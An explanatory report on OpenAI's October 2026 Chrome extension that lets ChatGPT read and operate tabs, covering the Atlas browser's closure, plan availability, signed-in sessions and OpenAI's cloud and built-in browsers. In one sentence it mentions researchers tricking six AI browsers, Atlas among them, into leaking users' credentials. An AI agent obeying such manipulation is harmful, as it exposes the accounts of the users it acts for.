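# ChatGPT in Chrome: OpenAI's October 2026 extension update for reading tabs and acting in them

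## What OpenAI released on 15 October 2026

On 15 October 2026, OpenAI updated its ChatGPT extension for Google Chrome. The updated extension lets ChatGPT read across the web pages a user has open. In a separate mode, it can also fill in forms, send messages, download files and sort open tabs into groups. OpenAI announced the update in a short thread on X, two months after shutting down Atlas, its own web browser. Some users could already do much of this, but the October release combined the features in one extension and offered it to "anyone who uses Chrome". OpenAI did not say how much of it people without a paid plan would get.

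### Tabs, sessions and agents

Chrome is Google's web browser, and it opens each page in its own tab. A browser extension is an add-on that users install to give the browser more features, such as blocking ads or storing passwords. Depending on the permissions the user grants at installation, an extension can work on a single site or read and change every page the browser loads.

When someone logs in to a website, the site usually stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, and the site treats those requests as coming from the person who logged in. This is called a signed-in session. An extension that works in the user's own Chrome works within those sessions too. If the user has logged in to Gmail, an AI model acting through the extension can open the mailbox without having the password.

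A browser agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating. For example, it can open a conference's registration page and fill in the form, whereas an ordinary chatbot asked how to register gives instructions. OpenAI is one of several companies with such a product. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, from its rival Anthropic, describes an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude click links, type, move between pages and fill out forms, using the user's existing logins.

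In Chrome, ChatGPT's Chat mode, used for questions and conversation, can read open tabs but cannot operate them. The newer Work mode can do both. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced Work mode on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks, whose progress the user can follow and whose important actions the user approves. If a user has a registration form open, they can ask Chat mode which documents it requires, or give Work mode their details and have it fill in the form. A mistake in Work mode can have consequences outside the conversation, such as a message already sent to someone else, whereas a user may notice a wrong answer in Chat mode and ignore it.

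### The announcement thread

The official ChatGPT account posted the thread, and its opening post drew 1.2 million views within about a day. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes the thread post by post. OpenAI began by saying it was "bringing the power of computer use to anyone who uses Chrome". Computer use is the industry's term for an AI model operating software through the screen by clicking and typing, as a person does.

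In the same post, OpenAI described the two modes. In Chat, ChatGPT can "look across your open tabs and gather info". In Work, it can "control your Chrome tabs", for example to send messages, fill out forms and download files. OpenAI also said ChatGPT could organise and group open tabs.

A second post described the sidebar, the ChatGPT panel that opens next to a web page. OpenAI wrote that "the full power of ChatGPT is now in your browser". In practice, the panel shows the user's entire ChatGPT history, and the user can choose Chat or Work there without leaving the site. OpenAI then posted example prompts and a link to the extension's page in the Chrome Web Store, where its description reads "Control your browser with ChatGPT". The thread ended with the line "Available for all ChatGPT plans."

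The example prompts give a better idea of the intended use than the slogans do. Rijo lists the seven prompts that Schoon (2026) reproduced from OpenAI in *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*, an article about the release for the news site 9to5Google. Three require only reading: comparing three couches by size, material, delivery time and return policy; checking several pricing pages against a list of requirements; and explaining an article in plain English. Two involve forms. In one, the user asks ChatGPT to complete an event registration from a written brief and stop before submitting it. In the other, ChatGPT fills out a form for a new dentist and then adds the appointment to two calendars.

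The remaining two tasks start with reading and end with writing somewhere else. One asks ChatGPT to collect vendors from the open tabs into the user's comparison sheet, with prices, features and links. The other asks it to compare contractors and draft an email to the one that suits a home renovation. Neither task is purely reading or purely acting, and the thread, as Rijo reports it, does not include an explanation of where Chat mode would stop. Chat can draft an email in its own window, but adding rows to a spreadsheet requires a tool that can change the spreadsheet.

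Gangwar (2026) notes in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* that the extension can draw on the user's ChatGPT history and on plugins (connections to outside services) as well as the tabs. In OpenAI's sofa demonstration, ChatGPT picks the best options based partly on what it already knows about the user. In Gangwar's other example, it pulls receipts from Gmail and submits them on an employer's reimbursement page. A form that ChatGPT completes may therefore contain facts from an old conversation that the user did not have in mind when making the request.

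Users can also start outside the sidebar by typing @Chrome in an ordinary ChatGPT message, which lets ChatGPT use the browser for that request. Owen (2026), in *What ChatGPT reading your Chrome tabs means for you*, relays a report from the technology site The Verge that this works from both ChatGPT's web app and its desktop app.

### What the extension could do before October

OpenAI had been working on Chrome along two lines, one for reading pages and one for operating them.

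The tab-reading features came first. The ChatGPT extension dates from 2024, according to TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* (2026), and at first it mostly let ChatGPT see which site the user was viewing. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI extended what it then called Side Chat. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* (2026) explains that users could now ask about a YouTube video, highlight a passage and ask about it, or refer to several open tabs in one question. The TechRadar reviewer opened four tabs (a weather forecast, a museum, a pizza restaurant and a hiking guide) and asked ChatGPT to plan a Saturday afternoon. It put the hike first because of the forecast, then lunch, and the museum last because it stayed open later and offered shelter from the rain. This was one informal trial, but it shows that ChatGPT could combine information from several tabs more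 than two months before OpenAI announced the ability in October.

The ability to operate pages in Chrome began with Codex, OpenAI's agent for software development. OpenAI released a Chrome extension for Codex on macOS and Windows on 7 May 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* (2026). Codex could use the signed-in sessions in the user's Chrome, work in several tabs in the background and enter data into web applications. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, describes uses well beyond programming. In its sample prompt, the user tells Codex to open Salesforce, a program for managing customer records, and update an account from call notes. The documentation also lists LinkedIn and Gmail as suitable sites. The extension was not available to users in the European Union or the United Kingdom at launch.

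The two lines came together over the summer. By August, OpenAI's guide *Using your computer and browser* told users of Work mode in the desktop app to type @Chrome when they wanted ChatGPT to read a dashboard or fill out a form on a site where they had already signed in. It also said the chat beside the page could change filters, open a report or complete a form. On 31 August, OpenAI announced that "the ChatGPT browser extension" now also supported Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. The announcement covered tab mentions, browser control and side chat under that one name, though Opera has no side chat.

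| Ability | Before 15 October 2026 | In the October release |
|---|---|---|
| Reading several open tabs | In Side Chat from 30 July (Tom's Guide) | In Chat mode |
| Operating tabs in signed-in sessions | Through Codex from 7 May (Neowin); through Work mode by August (OpenAI) | In Work mode |
| Tagging Chrome | From the desktop app (OpenAI) | From the desktop app or the web app (Owen) |
| Sidebar | Questions about pages, and some actions on them (OpenAI) | Entire ChatGPT history, with Chat and Work in one panel (Rijo) |
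| Grouping tabs | Codex grouped the tabs of its own tasks (OpenAI) | ChatGPT can also group the tabs the user has open (Rijo) |

Form filling, which OpenAI gives as an example of what Work mode can do, was already at least two months old, as was reading across tabs. The real additions are more modest. The sidebar now holds the user's whole conversation history and both modes. ChatGPT can also tidy the user's open tabs; in July, the closest equivalent was a prompt suggested by Tom's Guide that asked for advice on which tabs to close. Users can now tag Chrome from the web app as well, according to The Verge's report as Owen relays it. OpenAI's entry of 31 August had described browser tasks as starting "from the desktop app". If The Verge is right, web app users no longer need to go through the desktop app to give ChatGPT a browser task.

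The change in audience may matter more than any single feature. In May, a user had to install the Codex app, add a plugin within the app, and then install the extension. In October, OpenAI presented the same kind of control to everyone who uses Chrome. Its announcement thread used everyday examples involving couches and dentists.

Chrome already had similar features through Gemini, Google's own assistant. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026) quotes The Verge comparing Work mode's tab control to Gemini's "auto browse", which dates from January 2026. Reviewers had earlier likened the July side chat to Gemini in Chrome.

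### Which plans get tab control

Gangwar took "Available for all ChatGPT plans" to mean that every user, including those who pay nothing, gets the new features. Rijo concluded more cautiously that anyone can download the extension, but that the sources do not make clear whether tab control works on every plan. It may not work for all users of Free, the unpaid plan, and Go, a low-cost subscription, because tab control is part of Work mode, which OpenAI has not offered to those two plans everywhere.

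According to its release notes, OpenAI excluded Free and Go users from Work on the web and on phones when it introduced the mode on 9 July. A week later it announced an updated desktop app in which users choose between Chat and Work, and said the update was live for all plans on macOS and Windows. No entry up to 30 October lifts the exclusion on the web. Later entries also suggest that it remained in place. On 23 September, for example, OpenAI told Free and Go users that they could use voice in Chat, but that voice in Work required access to Work.

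Free and Go users can probably install the extension, have Chat mode read their open tabs, and get tab control by tagging Chrome from Work mode in the desktop app. OpenAI has not said, in the thread or the release notes, whether they can also start Work from the web app or the Chrome sidebar. The sidebar is harder to judge because OpenAI's post promised Chat and Work "side by side" there without mentioning any exception, but the sidebar might show a Work button to users who can't use it.

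Paying users also face limits. Work mode runs on a usage allowance that varies by plan, and on 29 October OpenAI doubled it for two of the three Pro subscriptions, the most expensive plans for individuals. The October thread gave no figure for how much browser work any plan includes. In company accounts, access also depends partly on the administrator. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI升级ChatGPT浏览器扩展*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that under OpenAI's guidance access depends on the version of the desktop app, the account's workspace settings and a gradual rollout. Availability on "all plans" therefore does not mean that every user has access.

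### A release without a release note

OpenAI's release notes, a dated public log of changes to ChatGPT, do not include the October update. The three entries for 15 October cover new voices for spoken conversation, a programme for academic laboratories, and the removal of a cap on the number of websites a subscriber can build with ChatGPT. The log also has no entry for the 30 July update, but it has one for the extension's arrival in other browsers on 31 August. OpenAI recorded no further change to the extension between 16 and 30 October. On 26 October it added the GPT-6.1 Terra model to Work mode for Plus and higher plans, and listed computer use among the tasks the model supports.

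The X thread is therefore the main first-hand account of what changed, but it consists of a few promotional posts and leaves out a good deal. Its line on eligibility covers plans but not countries, so it is unclear whether users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, whom OpenAI left out in May, could use tab control from the first day. The posts also address only Chrome users. The extension runs in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi too, but OpenAI did not say whether the fuller sidebar and tab grouping reached those browsers at the same time.

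OpenAI's wording is clear enough that Chat gathers information from tabs and Work controls them, but news coverage also blurred this distinction. Rijo compared the thread with Schoon's report and listed which mode controls the tabs as one of their differences. A reader who learns only that "ChatGPT" can now control Chrome might expect a question typed in Chat to trigger clicks in a bank account, or might give Work a task believing it will only read the tabs.

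## Why OpenAI closed its Atlas browser and moved into Chrome

Before OpenAI gave ChatGPT control of tabs in Chrome, it tried to persuade people to switch from Chrome to its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas lasted less than ten months, from 21 October 2025 to 9 August 2026. When OpenAI closed it, the company told users much more about what would replace Atlas than about why it no longer wanted its own browser.

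### What Atlas offered

OpenAI released Atlas worldwide on Apple's macOS for free and paying users. It built the browser on Chromium, the open-source code that also underlies Chrome (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AI a "rare once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink what a browser can be. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) reported that the company wanted ChatGPT to be where people start when they go online. Shares in Google's owner, Alphabet, were down 2.6% on the afternoon of the launch (Reuters, 2025).

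OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), describes a sidebar where users could ask ChatGPT about the page in front of them. If they switched on "browser memories", ChatGPT also kept details from the sites they visited, so they could later ask for all the job postings they had looked at the previous week. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT opened tabs and clicked through pages itself. In one example, it takes a recipe, finds a grocery store, adds the ingredients to a cart and orders them.

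OpenAI said versions for Windows, iOS and Android were "coming soon", but none came out. Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, writes that this put Atlas behind Chrome and Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Atlas's design may have slowed a Windows version. According to *OpenAI都撤了，AI浏览器只剩一条窄路*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, OpenAI ran Chromium as a separate background process and built nearly all of the visible interface with Apple's programming tools. OpenAI would have had to rebuild that interface for Windows.

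OpenAI kept improving the Mac version for several months. Its release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, list separate user profiles in December, tab groups in January and, on 18 February 2026, a button that had ChatGPT sort open tabs into groups. Atlas users had this automatic grouping almost eight months before OpenAI advertised it for Chrome. In July, the newest entry in the notes was still from 10 March.

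### What the agent in Atlas could not do

Agent mode could work on sites where the user had already logged in, and OpenAI's launch post listed several safeguards against the resulting risks:

- The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions.
- It could not reach other apps on the computer or the file system.
- On certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, it paused to make sure that the user was watching.
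- Users could run it logged out, which limited its access to private data and the risk of it acting in their name.

The OpenAI release notes add that the agent could not use saved passwords or autofill data, and could not read or write ChatGPT's memories. The pages it visited did not appear in the user's browsing history.

OpenAI now advertises file downloads for the extension, but the agent in Atlas could not download files. People using Atlas could still download them themselves. OpenAI's release notes up to March 2026 do not mention lifting the ban on downloads by the agent. For the Chrome extension, OpenAI's documentation lists "Manage your downloads" among the permissions requested at installation. According to the same documentation, Codex can use saved memories while it works in Chrome if the user has turned memories on.

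In October 2025, OpenAI presented Atlas's ban on downloads as a safeguard. When it closed Atlas, it listed downloads in its closure notice among the improvements users would get by moving to ChatGPT, but did not explain the change.

### From the merger plan to the shutdown

On 19 March 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the browser in one desktop program, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (2026). This was the first public sign that Atlas would close, although OpenAI had not yet announced a closure.

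OpenAI announced the closure of Atlas on 9 July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the post that introduced Work mode. The post also announced a desktop app with a built-in browser and an update that put ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar. James Sun, who led OpenAI's browser work, gave 9 August as the target date for the shutdown.

Users had about 30 days to save their data. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told them to export their bookmarks as a file and import it into another browser. It warned that open tabs and browsing history might not transfer, and advised users to bookmark or copy any pages they needed. OpenAI contradicted itself on cookies, promising export options "where available" but saying elsewhere on the page that users could not import cookies or active sessions into another browser. Many users would therefore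 have had to log in to their sites again.

ChatGPT conversations were safe because OpenAI stored them separately from the browser's data. The company gave no instructions there for saved passwords or browser memories, although it had encouraged new users to import their passwords into Atlas.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

Sun explained that OpenAI had learned from Atlas and was applying the lessons elsewhere, in a statement quoted at length in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Killing the Atlas Web Browser*. He thanked users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" and said they had taught the company how agents could help people on the web. Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) presents the closure as a result of the new features announced that day. Sun's statement does not explain why OpenAI closed Atlas instead of keeping it while applying those lessons elsewhere.

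Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief of applications, had given a fuller reason in March. In a note to employees cited by Reuters, she wrote that OpenAI had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks". In a public post reproduced by TechSpot, she confirmed the plan and wrote that when new bets start to work, as Codex had, a company should "double down on them and avoid distractions".

Competition was part of the reason OpenAI closed Atlas. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* relays a report that Simo told staff to treat Anthropic's growing popularity as a "wake-up call" and said "side quests" had distracted the company. OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, also described a future without side quests or fragmented interfaces in April. These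 remarks explain well why OpenAI wanted fewer separate products, but they don't single out Atlas as a failure.

When OpenAI released the Codex extension for Chrome in May, it also observed that most of the common workflows took place in a browser after Codex gained the ability to operate a computer, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension* (2026). This explains why an agent needs access to a browser, but not why OpenAI chose Chrome over Atlas. OpenAI gives the reason for choosing Chrome in the extension's documentation, which recommends the extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in sessions.

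### What commentators inferred from usage

Outside OpenAI, the usual explanation was that too few people used Atlas. The company published no user count in its launch post or closure notices. The closest substitute is a monthly estimate from HUMAN Security, which helps websites detect and manage automated visitors, of how the AI agent traffic it observes is split between products.

| Month in 2026 | Comet | Claude's Chrome extension | Atlas | ChatGPT Agent |
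|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 48.1% | 17.3% | 21.3% | 8.6% |
| May | 47.0% | 18.6% | 20.3% | Nearly 9% |
| June | 47.6% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| July | 47.1% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 6.1% |
| August | 40.7% | 22.0% | 4.1% | 19.8% |

PPC Land used the May figures to suggest why OpenAI may have preferred a browsing feature inside ChatGPT to a separate app competing with Comet. The trend supports this better than the ranking does, because Atlas was losing ground to an extension before OpenAI announced the closure. HUMAN Security ranked Atlas second in April, which is respectable for a browser that ran only on Macs, but found that its traffic fell by 9.2% in May and that Anthropic's extension overtook it in June.

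These figures are shares of agent traffic on the sites HUMAN Security monitors, not of users. Someone who used Atlas but never its agent mode would presumably not appear in them, and a few heavy users could account for much of the traffic.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost its agent users by closing Atlas. In July, Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, an older OpenAI product, together made up 21.6% of the traffic in HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). HUMAN Security's August report, which counted Codex for the first time, put OpenAI's products at about 31%. The company suggests that ChatGPT Agent took over traffic from Atlas. Its Codex figure combines the browser inside the app with the Chrome extension, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Chrome.

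Low usage might also have had little to do with the browser. The Information reported that ChatGPT Agent reached about four million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below one million a few months later. A person with knowledge of the product said people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The agent in Atlas could also be slow. TMTPost cites a public test in which it took around ten minutes to add three items to an Amazon cart, longer than doing so by hand. An extension lets users keep their current browser, but it does not make the agent faster or give people a reason to want one.

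### The case for an extension

Moving into Chrome makes sense if people will not switch browsers, the work needs the logins they already have, and an extension can do enough of what a browser does. If all three are true, maintaining a browser is a large expense for little benefit.

Chrome had 73.2% of worldwide web traffic in October 2025, according to the StatCounter figure in EMARKETER's *Agentic AI browsers face a towering barrier to entry*. When Atlas came out, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* questioned why anyone would leave Chrome for something so similar. It gave the example of Arc, a browser that barely passed one million downloads in Apple's App Store even though its makers spent years on new features.

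Comet is the best evidence that some people will change browsers to get an agent. It produced nearly half of the measured agent traffic for most of 2026, and HUMAN Security concluded in April that people install and use AI browsers like any other browser. Comet's share fell in August, but total agent traffic grew by 27% that month, so Comet's own traffic still rose by roughly a tenth. Most Chrome users have shown no sign of switching, and OpenAI wanted to reach them. We can't infer much from Atlas about whether they would switch, because it was never available to Windows users.

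**Existing logins.** A new browser starts with none of the signed-in sessions that an agent finds in the user's own Chrome. OpenAI partly addressed this in January 2026 by letting Atlas users import cookies from Chrome as well as passwords. But an import copies only the sessions that exist at the time, and people who still use Chrome for most things will keep logging in there.

The traffic figures suggest that many tasks need no login. In August, 80% of the agent activity that HUMAN Security observed took place on product and search pages. Only 7.1% involved user accounts, and 2.1% involved checkout or payment. However, nearly all of this traffic went to shops, media sites and travel sites. Business software received only 0.67%, so the sample is weak evidence about the office work that OpenAI was trying to win. The premise that tasks need a login holds for office work and for personal tasks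 such as email, but not for comparing products.

TMTPost finds that OpenAI preserved most of Atlas's four main functions across the extension, the desktop app and a browser on OpenAI's servers. It lists those functions as tasks across several sites, work inside logged-in sites, awareness of several tabs, and memory of past browsing. Memory was reduced the most, because ChatGPT no longer records what users look at from site to site, so users have to supply the important details themselves.

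In return, OpenAI saves a lot of engineering work. The technical lead of Phi Browser, a small AI browser, told TMTPost that a few engineers can start an AI extension for Chrome, whereas a full AI browser commonly takes ten times the effort or more. Zhao Jiangjie, who works on AI agents, put the difference at three to ten times for development, security and testing. Both estimates come from outsiders, and OpenAI has not published its own costs.

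The Phi Browser lead also said that an extension can do only what the browser's maker allows, which will soon constrain an agent that needs to manage windows and tabs as freely as a person does. Developers who try to work around those limits may end up rebuilding half a browser next to Chrome. An extension does appear to be enough for form filling and the other tasks in OpenAI's October examples, but it is less clear that it would be enough for an agent that manages a user's browsing all day.

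### What OpenAI gave up by relying on Google

A company that makes its own browser can build restrictions on an AI agent into it. In Atlas, OpenAI gave the agent its own clipboard, blocked its access to saved passwords, and added a switch in the address bar that hid a site from ChatGPT. In Chrome, Google decides which permissions an extension can request and how the browser describes them to users. OpenAI can only add its own checks to Google's design.

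A company that controls a browser's design also has to maintain the browser. When OpenAI urged Atlas users to move, it reminded them that browsers need ongoing security work. Google does that work for Chrome. Owning the browser also did not solve the agent's security problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) mentions researchers who tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' credentials.

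Closing Atlas was a commercial loss for OpenAI. At the launch, Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* pointed out that a browser would let OpenAI follow what users did outside ChatGPT and help its agents shop for people by letting the company handle logins itself. Platformer also saw Atlas as a defensive move. Many people reached ChatGPT through Chrome, and Google would want Chrome to do more of what ChatGPT did, so OpenAI was trying to win some of those users first. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* argues that without Atlas, OpenAI has no way to draw people away from Chrome, and that Google keeps the advantage of its browsing data.

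OpenAI now distributes its extension through Google's store, for Google's browser, in competition with Google's Gemini. If Google changes what extensions may do, OpenAI has to adapt. Gemini does not face the same limits because Google can give it whatever access to Chrome it likes, as the Phi Browser lead acknowledged to TMTPost.

Google has so far carried both OpenAI's and Anthropic's extensions in its store. It may also have reason to be cautious with Gemini. TMTPost argues that people click on fewer search adverts as agents do more for them, so Google may not want to change Chrome too radically.

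Atlas also depended partly on Google. It ran on Chromium, which Google leads, and its users could install extensions from Google's store. The ChatGPT extension also works in other browsers, which gives OpenAI some protection if Google makes a decision that affects only Chrome, but those browsers use Chromium too.

### Whether OpenAI left the browser market

Some commentators argue that OpenAI did not give up on browsers. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, says the company only changed its strategy. TechRadar and Thurrott also describe Atlas as moving into the desktop app. The app's built-in browser is good evidence for this view. It has tabs, downloads, autofill and support for password managers. It runs on Windows as well as Macs, so Windows users got a browser from OpenAI on the day the company announced the end of Atlas.

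This also makes OpenAI less dependent on Google. If Google restricted the extension, OpenAI's agent could still browse the web through the desktop app or the browser on OpenAI's servers, though without the user's Chrome sessions.

However, Atlas has no real successor as a rival to Chrome for everyday browsing. The built-in browser is part of an app that people open to use ChatGPT. OpenAI gave Atlas users step-by-step instructions for importing their bookmarks into Chrome, and did not suggest moving them to the built-in browser.

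## Whose browser and whose logins the agent uses

After Atlas closed, ChatGPT could still browse in the user's own Chrome through the extension, in the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser, and in a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer at OpenAI. It can open pages, click and fill in forms in all three, but each has its own cookies. A request to check an electricity bill may therefore work at once in Chrome but stop at a login page in the other two.

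In the desktop app, users type @Chrome to choose their regular browser or @Browser to choose the built-in one, according to OpenAI. When someone starts a Work task on the web or a phone, ChatGPT decides whether to use the cloud browser, so users don't have to select it. ChatGPT may use a connected app instead, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The Verge reported in October that users can also tag Chrome from the web app. If so, the tag determines whether ChatGPT uses the logins in their own Chrome or those in the cloud browser.

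### How a cookie gives the agent access

The cookie that keeps a user signed in typically contains a long random identifier. When a customer logs in to an electricity company's site, for example, the site checks the password and perhaps a security code, then records which customer the identifier belongs to. With each later request, the site uses the identifier to look up the customer and returns that customer's bills.

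After the user logs in, the site identifies them by a cookie. If ChatGPT clicks "View bill" in the user's Chrome, Chrome sends the same cookie as for the user's own click, and the site returns the same page. This access lasts until the session expires or the user logs out, though some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change.

Deleting or withholding the cookie removes the access. In the cloud browser, clearing a site's data signs the user out of that site. OpenAI explained that the agent did not use existing cookies in Atlas's logged-out mode.

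Many people stay logged in to the sites they use every day, so an agent in their Chrome may start with access to their email, shopping accounts and employer's systems, including accounts unrelated to the task. *Codex for Chrome* (2026), a commentator's blog post about the extension OpenAI released in May, also lists OAuth tokens, which let one service use an account at another, and saved passwords that Chrome fills in automatically. Even an expired session may not keep the agent out for long if Chrome fills in the login form and the agent only has to click the button.

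By default, ChatGPT asks the user before it uses each new website. But this limit comes from OpenAI's software. The websites themselves will not require the agent to log in, because the user is already logged in.

Users can limit which accounts ChatGPT can reach by setting up a separate Chrome profile, which has its own cookies. OpenAI tells users to install the extension in the profile they are using. If someone installed it in a new profile and logged in there only to their electricity company, ChatGPT would have no session for their email or bank. They would also lose much of the convenience the extension is meant to offer.

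The cloud browser starts with no accounts and does not use the open tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies or extensions in the user's personal browser. But it keeps the logins that users give it. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) describes signing in to two sites from an iPhone and then using both from a Mac, because the sessions were in the cloud browser and not on either device. After months of use, the browser could be signed in to a dozen accounts. The built-in browser also starts without the user's Chrome logins and keeps new ones, which users can clear in the desktop app's settings.

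### The three browsers compared

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and for tasks users want to keep inside the app. It recommends Chrome when a task needs existing logins, open tabs or Chrome extensions. The cloud browser is for tasks users want to hand over and leave.

| | User's own Chrome | Built-in browser | Cloud browser |
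|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies and logins | Those already in the Chrome profile | Its own, on the user's computer | Its own, on OpenAI's remote computer |
| Can the user watch? | Yes, in a group of Chrome tabs | Yes, the user and ChatGPT see the same page | Through progress in the conversation, or by taking over the live browser |
| Does work continue with the computer off? | No | No | Yes, until ChatGPT needs information, a login or a confirmation |
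| How passwords are entered | Often not needed; otherwise on the site's login page | On the site's login page, with autofill and password managers available | In a secure form, with support for password managers |
| Plans | Extension on all plans; tab control on Free and Go is uncertain | Desktop app on all plans; some features may depend on the plan | Paid plans except Go, in supported regions |

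Chrome and the built-in browser run on the user's computer, so they stop when it does and are easier to supervise than the cloud browser. In the built-in browser, the user can select part of a page and leave ChatGPT a comment about it. Someone who gives the cloud browser a task and puts their phone away will probably see a mistake only after ChatGPT has made it, unless the step required confirmation.

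### The cloud browser's sign-in form

The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and cannot use the logins in Chrome, so users need a way to enter a password there without typing it into the conversation. OpenAI added one on 25 August 2026, when it extended the cloud browser to websites that require a login. When ChatGPT reaches a supported login page, it pauses and asks the user to sign in.

Before the user sees the request, a second AI model checks it for signs of phishing (using a fake page to steal passwords) and checks where the user's information will go. The user can look at the website's address, a preview of the form and the live page, then enter a username, a password and, if the site asks for one, a security code. OpenAI says that the username and password go directly to the remote browser, that the model cannot see them, and that ChatGPT does not store them.

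The form keeps the password from ChatGPT, so the model cannot repeat it in a conversation or type it into the wrong site. The form doesn't restrict what ChatGPT can do in the account, though. Once the user has signed in, the cloud browser has a session cookie, and ChatGPT can open the pages that the site shows to that user. OpenAI relies on separate confirmations to stop ChatGPT from making a payment or a booking without asking.

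On 2 December, OpenAI gave some users a quicker way to log in to websites in the cloud browser. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), "dots", assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between chats, can now sign in with saved logins if the user approves. Users can keep those logins in 1Password, their phone's password manager or ChatGPT Password Manager. With 1Password, the user picks the login and checks the website address, and OpenAI says the model does not see the password.

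The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. None of this protects a password that the user pastes into the chat or puts in a document. Xcelcor also found no published list of the websites that support these logins, so users may have to try a site to find out.

### Comparing electricity plans in each browser

OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to sign in to a utility account and compare plans. To work out whether a night-time electricity tariff would be cheaper than a customer's current one, ChatGPT needs the current rate, several months of usage and the company's other tariffs.

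If the customer is already logged in to their account in Chrome, ChatGPT can open the account page, read the figures and work out the cost of each tariff. It may also read the customer's address and payment history if they are on the same pages. The customer is also signed in to other accounts in the same browser, although this task requires none of them.

The problems are likely to be ordinary ones. The company's site may have logged the customer out for inactivity, or the customer may have installed the extension in a different Chrome profile. A customer with accounts for two homes may have the wrong account open, so ChatGPT could base its comparison on the wrong meter. OpenAI advises users to check the active account before they let ChatGPT continue.

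OpenAI notes that the customer may have to log in again in the built-in browser, even if they are already logged in on Chrome. They can then watch ChatGPT go through the tariffs and correct it if it misreads a rate. If they have never used this browser, the electricity account is the only one it can open. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the customer is already logged in there. Accepting lets the customer skip a login, but it also moves the task into the browser that has all their other accounts.

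With the cloud browser, the customer can start the task on a phone, approve the website, complete the sign-in form and leave. ChatGPT can reach the electricity account and any others still signed in from earlier tasks, but nothing in the customer's Chrome. However, the electricity account stays signed in on OpenAI's computer until the session expires or the customer clears it.

The cloud browser may also fail to reach the tariffs, because some websites block automated browsers. OpenAI warns that a site may refuse the cloud browser even if the site works normally in the user's own browser.

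Voorhees ran into several such problems when trying the new login feature the day after its release. It did not work at all from Safari on a Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked the login, and in other cases ChatGPT asked Voorhees to take over but the controls had frozen or the login panel did not appear. The feature worked better on an iPhone. ChatGPT got into one site with a simple username and password, but Voorhees had to solve several CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to distinguish people from software) by hand to get into Apple's dashboard for affiliate links. ChatGPT then collected and analysed the data as requested.

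This was one person's experience in August, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. It suggests that logging in was a bigger obstacle than reading the pages afterwards. A customer whose electricity company uses a simple login form would have had a fair chance of success.

OpenAI is trying to persuade websites to admit the cloud browser by making it easy to identify. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that each request carries a cryptographic signature and gives chatgpt.com as its source. A website can check the signature against OpenAI's public keys, then either let the request through its defences or block it.

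If a site blocks the cloud browser, OpenAI suggests trying a different site or opening the page in the user's own browser. An electricity company's site, for example, may be less likely to block a browser that the customer has used before, but it could still block an agent because of the way it clicks and types.

For a single comparison like this one, a customer at a computer gains little from using Chrome instead of the built-in browser, except avoiding one login. Chrome makes more sense when a task involves several signed-in sites, such as copying receipts from a mailbox to an employer's expenses page, because the customer would otherwise have to log in to each one.

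### Gemini auto browse and Claude in Chrome

Google and Anthropic also offer agents that act in the user's own Chrome. Google launched Gemini's auto browse on 28 January 2026. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the clicking and typing happen on the user's device, while the AI model runs in the cloud. Anthropic piloted its extension in 2025 and made it available to all paying customers in August 2026, as it announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

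All three products can use the sessions the user already has in Chrome. They differ more when a site asks for a password. Google's *The new era of browsing* says auto browse can sign in with Google Password Manager if the user gives permission. Gemini can therefore get into accounts where the user has saved a password but is not logged in. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the password manager does not share the passwords with Gemini, and that users can see and remove the sites they have allowed.

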